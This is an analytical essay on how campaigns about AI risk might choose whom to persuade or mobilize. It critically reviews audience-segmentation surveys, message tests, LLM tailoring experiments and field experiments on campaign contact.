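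Trying to persuade people can also put them off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. When the stated aim was to persuade rather than inform, people found the contact less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they thought less of the organization behind it. Because people were reacting to an imagined campaign, the results do not show that anyone would be harder to persuade. But they suggest that a campaign that pays to reach people who avoid the subject should not assume it will shift their views as much as it shifted those of volunteers.

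### Whom campaigners call persuadable

Campaigners rarely do this arithmetic. They usually survey the public, sort people into types and choose the types that look promising.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is one of the largest such exercises, with more than 10,000 respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe the method. Researchers interviewed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Each person answered fifteen questions by placing themselves between two opposed statements. The researchers used a statistical procedure to reduce the answers to a few underlying dimensions, then sorted people into 20 groups with a clustering algorithm. Seismic selected five of the groups based on their readiness to take civic action and either their concern about AI or their exposure to it at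 work.

One of the five groups, the "World Guardians," follows the news closely, votes, signs petitions and worries about AI's effect on society, and 60 percent of its members already think there is too little regulation of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues begin their discussion of these groups by asking who is "easiest to convince" and conclude that they are the easiest to mobilize, which is a different claim. People who already agree have little room to be convinced, and the survey doesn't show whether a message would move them to act. Seismic, a nonprofit that wants the public to engage with AI's risks, has an interest in finding an audience that is ready to do so.

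Diffusion's *California AI Compass* comes closer to measuring persuasion, because it asked people about policies before and after showing them messages. It surveyed 1,400 Californians in spring 2025 and sorted them by attitude into five groups, two of which it calls persuadable.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI's future | Verdict | Largest reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 18% | Locked in | +9 |
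| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | – | Already allies | – |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 75% | Persuadable | +9 |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 96% | Persuadable | +14 |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 63% | Unlikely to mobilize | +9 |

The judgments about who can be persuaded don't match the shifts in people's answers well. The Market Optimists, whose views are supposedly fixed, moved nine points toward civil rights protections and eight toward privacy protections, the same as the whole sample. The Cautiously Disengaged, who know little about AI, moved nine points on human oversight and tended to become more favorable to regulation during the survey. The shifts concern different policies, and the smaller groups have only about 200 members each, so the ranking of groups could easily change in another sample. There was also no control group, so some of the shifts might have come simply from answering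 questions about AI for twenty minutes.

The report also advises against starting with the Cautiously Disengaged, on the grounds that they are the most susceptible to the industry's message. They rated that message 63 percent convincing, however, while the Hopeful Regulators rated it 75 percent and the Alarmed Populists 72 percent. Diffusion's partners included TechEquity Collaborative, which advocates regulating the technology industry, and the report refers to the industry's message as the opponent's. The report seems to use "persuadable" to mean people who are worried, sympathetic and politically useful.

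Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) has the opposite purpose, which is to find out how to win British people over to AI. Teneo is a consultancy that sells communications advice to companies. Teneo defined "swing voters" as people who neither supported nor opposed greater use of AI, or didn't know. They were more likely than people in the country as a whole to lack a degree (75 percent against 67) and to have a household income below £50,000 (80 percent against 72).

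Teneo identified these 421 people after most of them had read an argument for AI. If an argument persuaded 30 of 100 undecided readers, only the other 70 would count as swing voters. The profile therefore partly describes people who resisted the argument. Others may be indifferent or firmly moderate.

But Teneo also ran an experiment that randomly assigned 2,004 adults to read nothing or one of five arguments of about 150 words. Support for greater use of AI was 45 percent in the control group and 56 percent among people who read that AI would improve public services, especially the National Health Service. The other four arguments made no clear difference. With about 330 people in each group, the true effect of the public services argument could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points, and the 11-point estimate is probably somewhat too high because it was the largest of five.

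Teneo found no demographic group that responded differently from the rest, so this experiment did not show who was persuadable. Teneo also asked for people's opinions only once, so we can't tell whether the extra supporters had been undecided or opposed. The experiment does show that companies can move opinion about AI too, so the unsure people whom safety campaigners hope to reach may hear from the industry first.

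### Messages people like

Campaigners who choose a message by asking people what they find compelling run into a similar problem. The reassurance that AI can be developed safely was believable to about 63 percent of Teneo's participants and relevant to 60 percent. The public services argument got similar ratings, 64 and 56 percent. But compared with the control group, support for AI was 11 points higher among people who read the public services argument and no higher among people who read the reassurance.

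Chen and colleagues note that perceived and actual persuasiveness are rarely correlated. This weakens the evidence from Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, in which people picked the most and least compelling messages from sets drawn from a pool of 18, three on each of six themes. The test ranked the messages but could not show whether they changed opinions about AI, because it did not measure those opinions before and after and had no control group.

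Even the ranking of themes is uncertain, because each theme had only three messages. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, the middle of the scale. A different set of three messages about extinction might also have done better or worse.

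Trippenbach and colleagues treat the jobs messages, which came first, as the most likely to mobilize people. Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt this. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the subject to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, the pessimistic speech about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested raised demand for government action but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Before presenting the test, Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people avoid reminders of death and so dismiss warnings of extinction, though they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

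### Does tailoring the message help?

If a campaign can't tell who is persuadable, it might instead give each person the argument most likely to work on them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 3,700 Americans in two experiments, one on immigration and one on what schools should teach. A language model argued against each person's existing position. Some people got a generic message, some got one tailored to their personal traits and beliefs, and others had a conversation with the model.

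Most versions moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of about 1.5 points, so any benefit from tailoring was probably smaller than that. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also found no advantage from tailoring in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and their untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

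Other researchers have found some benefit from matching messages to people. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues first tested many messages to learn which worked best on which kinds of people. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to see a message matched to their characteristics, a message picked at random, the single message that had tested best overall, or, as a control, only the plain facts. The matched messages were the most persuasive on immigration, but their advantage was smaller on the other policy tested. MIT News reported that matching on one characteristic worked as well as matching on several, so a campaign would gain nothing from a detailed profile of each voter.

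Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, are more positive about matching advertisements to personality, estimating that it would persuade an additional 2,490 people per 100,000. However, they measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, and ratings of this kind were misleading in Teneo's study.

A campaign on AI risk would probably gain more by finding one good message and showing it to everyone than by trying to target the people most open to persuasion. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 of their own advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive poorly predicted which ones, so campaigns had to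 test them to find out. With roughly 800 people per advertisement, such tests can compare average effects but are far too small to show whether moderately aware people responded most.

All of this concerns which message to send. Even if tailoring fails completely, campaigns would still benefit from knowing whom to contact, because the same generic message may move one group by ten points and another by two.

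### Finding persuadable people by experiment

Real campaigns move people much less than survey experiments do. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by canvassing, phone, mail or advertising. The paper's best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero.

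"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" estimates that campaign contact has no effect on vote choice on average, with two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded voters when they contacted them long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, though it then faded. They also persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put unusual effort into identifying persuadable voters. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by. AI risk still resembles those contests more than a choice between a Democrat and a Republican, so an average effect of zero is probably too pessimistic for it, at least until the parties divide more clearly on the issue.

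The second exception shows how a campaign can find persuadable people. Working America, a canvassing organization linked to the labor movement, ran field experiments early in the 2016 campaign. It contacted a random selection of voters, surveyed them along with voters it had not contacted, and looked for the groups in which the two sets of answers differed most. It then sent its canvassers to those groups. Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition would have. In follow-up experiments, the same groups remained persuadable until election day.

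The follow-up experiments were essential because the largest effect found in any group in a single test is often partly luck. Suppose a campaign on AI risk divides the public into 20 groups, as Seismic did, and tests a message on 600 people in each, showing it to half of them. Even if the message works equally well on everyone, the group with the largest measured effect will on average appear to beat the others by more than seven points. A second test on new people from that group would expose the mistake. A campaign could reduce the problem by comparing only a few groups chosen beforehand, such as people with low, moderate and high awareness of AI.

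A campaign should also wait before measuring its effect. Five weeks after the teacher's video or the conversation with the chatbot, Chen and colleagues interviewed 3,412 of their participants again, and the 13-point rise in support for in-state tuition had shrunk to about 5 points. On an average of three related questions, which is more reliable than a single question, more than half of the effect remained.

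Fading affects which group to target only if people's shifts fade at different rates, which they may. Attentive people come across reminders in the news that the campaign doesn't have to pay for, but they also hear more from the other side. A newcomer like those at Harvard might hear neither and forget. Nobody has compared how long warnings about AI last among people with different levels of awareness.

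The date of the decision also matters because persuasion fades. A ballot-measure campaign can concentrate its spending in the last few weeks, but supporters of a bill that might come to a vote at any time in the next two years can't. If they need to renew the message every five weeks, they will have to contact people about ten times a year to keep them persuaded.

### Persuading the unsure or mobilizing the worried?

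A campaign can try to get people who are already worried to act, rather than change anyone's opinion. The case for this is strongest when most people agree with the campaign but politicians hear little from them. Large majorities of both parties already favor keeping AI under human control, but few voters in Jain's poll named AI as a top issue. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and lobbyists settle it among themselves.

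In a hypothetical congressional district with 500,000 adults, 350,000 want stricter rules for AI, and one in a thousand of those supporters calls their representative about it, for a total of 350 calls. A persuasion campaign that raises support by one percentage point would add 5,000 supporters and, if they are as likely to call as the others, five calls. A mobilization campaign that gets two supporters in a thousand to call instead of one would add 350 calls.

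The answer could be the opposite for a ballot measure on a data center. If the district is evenly split, the same 5,000 converts might decide the result. Their votes would count as much as those of longstanding supporters, even though they would probably hold their opinions less firmly.

Persuasion can also be worthwhile when most people already agree with the campaign. Many people who support rules for AI have thought little about them, and Teneo's experiment suggests that a single well-chosen paragraph can make people noticeably friendlier to the technology. If companies use such messages widely and safety campaigners speak only to their own supporters, the majority could shrink. Persuading unsure people now may also make some of them easier to mobilize later, and having supporters in both parties makes it riskier for either party to oppose regulation. Stories about real incidents may be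 especially useful, because conservative focus groups received them better than warnings from executives.

Mobilization is harder than the example suggests, because a message is unlikely to double the number of callers. Aggarwal et al. (2023) studied an $8.9 million digital advertising campaign against Donald Trump in the 2020 election, aimed at 2 million voters with low or moderate levels of political information. Eight months of ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. The ads seem to have slightly raised turnout among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and slightly lowered it among people who leaned toward Trump, a difference of about 0.7 points. Personal contact works better, according to the field experiments that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite, but it costs much more per person.

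Choosing whom to mobilize also requires an experiment. Suppose 40 percent of the World Guardians would sign a petition on AI without being asked and 42 percent would sign if a campaign asked them, while the figures for a less active group are 5 and 12 percent. The World Guardians would supply most of the signatures, and the campaign would look successful, but it would gain only 2 signatures per hundred people it asked, compared with 7 in the other group. Seismic's method would select the World Guardians because it selects people for their readiness to act.

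The issue that mobilizes people also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over jobs and children to produce measures such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for companies, which would also help against catastrophic risks. The environmental movement grew in roughly this way, from separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. But Trippenbach and colleagues recognize that lawmakers could respond only with age limits for chatbots. Parents who called their representative about chatbots might then consider the matter settled, and a campaign that had never explained the larger risk to them would have to start over.

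A campaign therefore has good reason to begin with people who already agree if it is backing a popular bill in Congress, and with people who are unsure if it is backing a close ballot measure. There is stronger evidence that messages change what people say about AI than that they get people to act. A campaign could test both effects on the same voter list by randomly assigning some people a persuasive message, some a request to call their representative, and some nothing. A few weeks later, it would compare opinions and calls across the three groups, separately for people with low, moderate and high political awareness.
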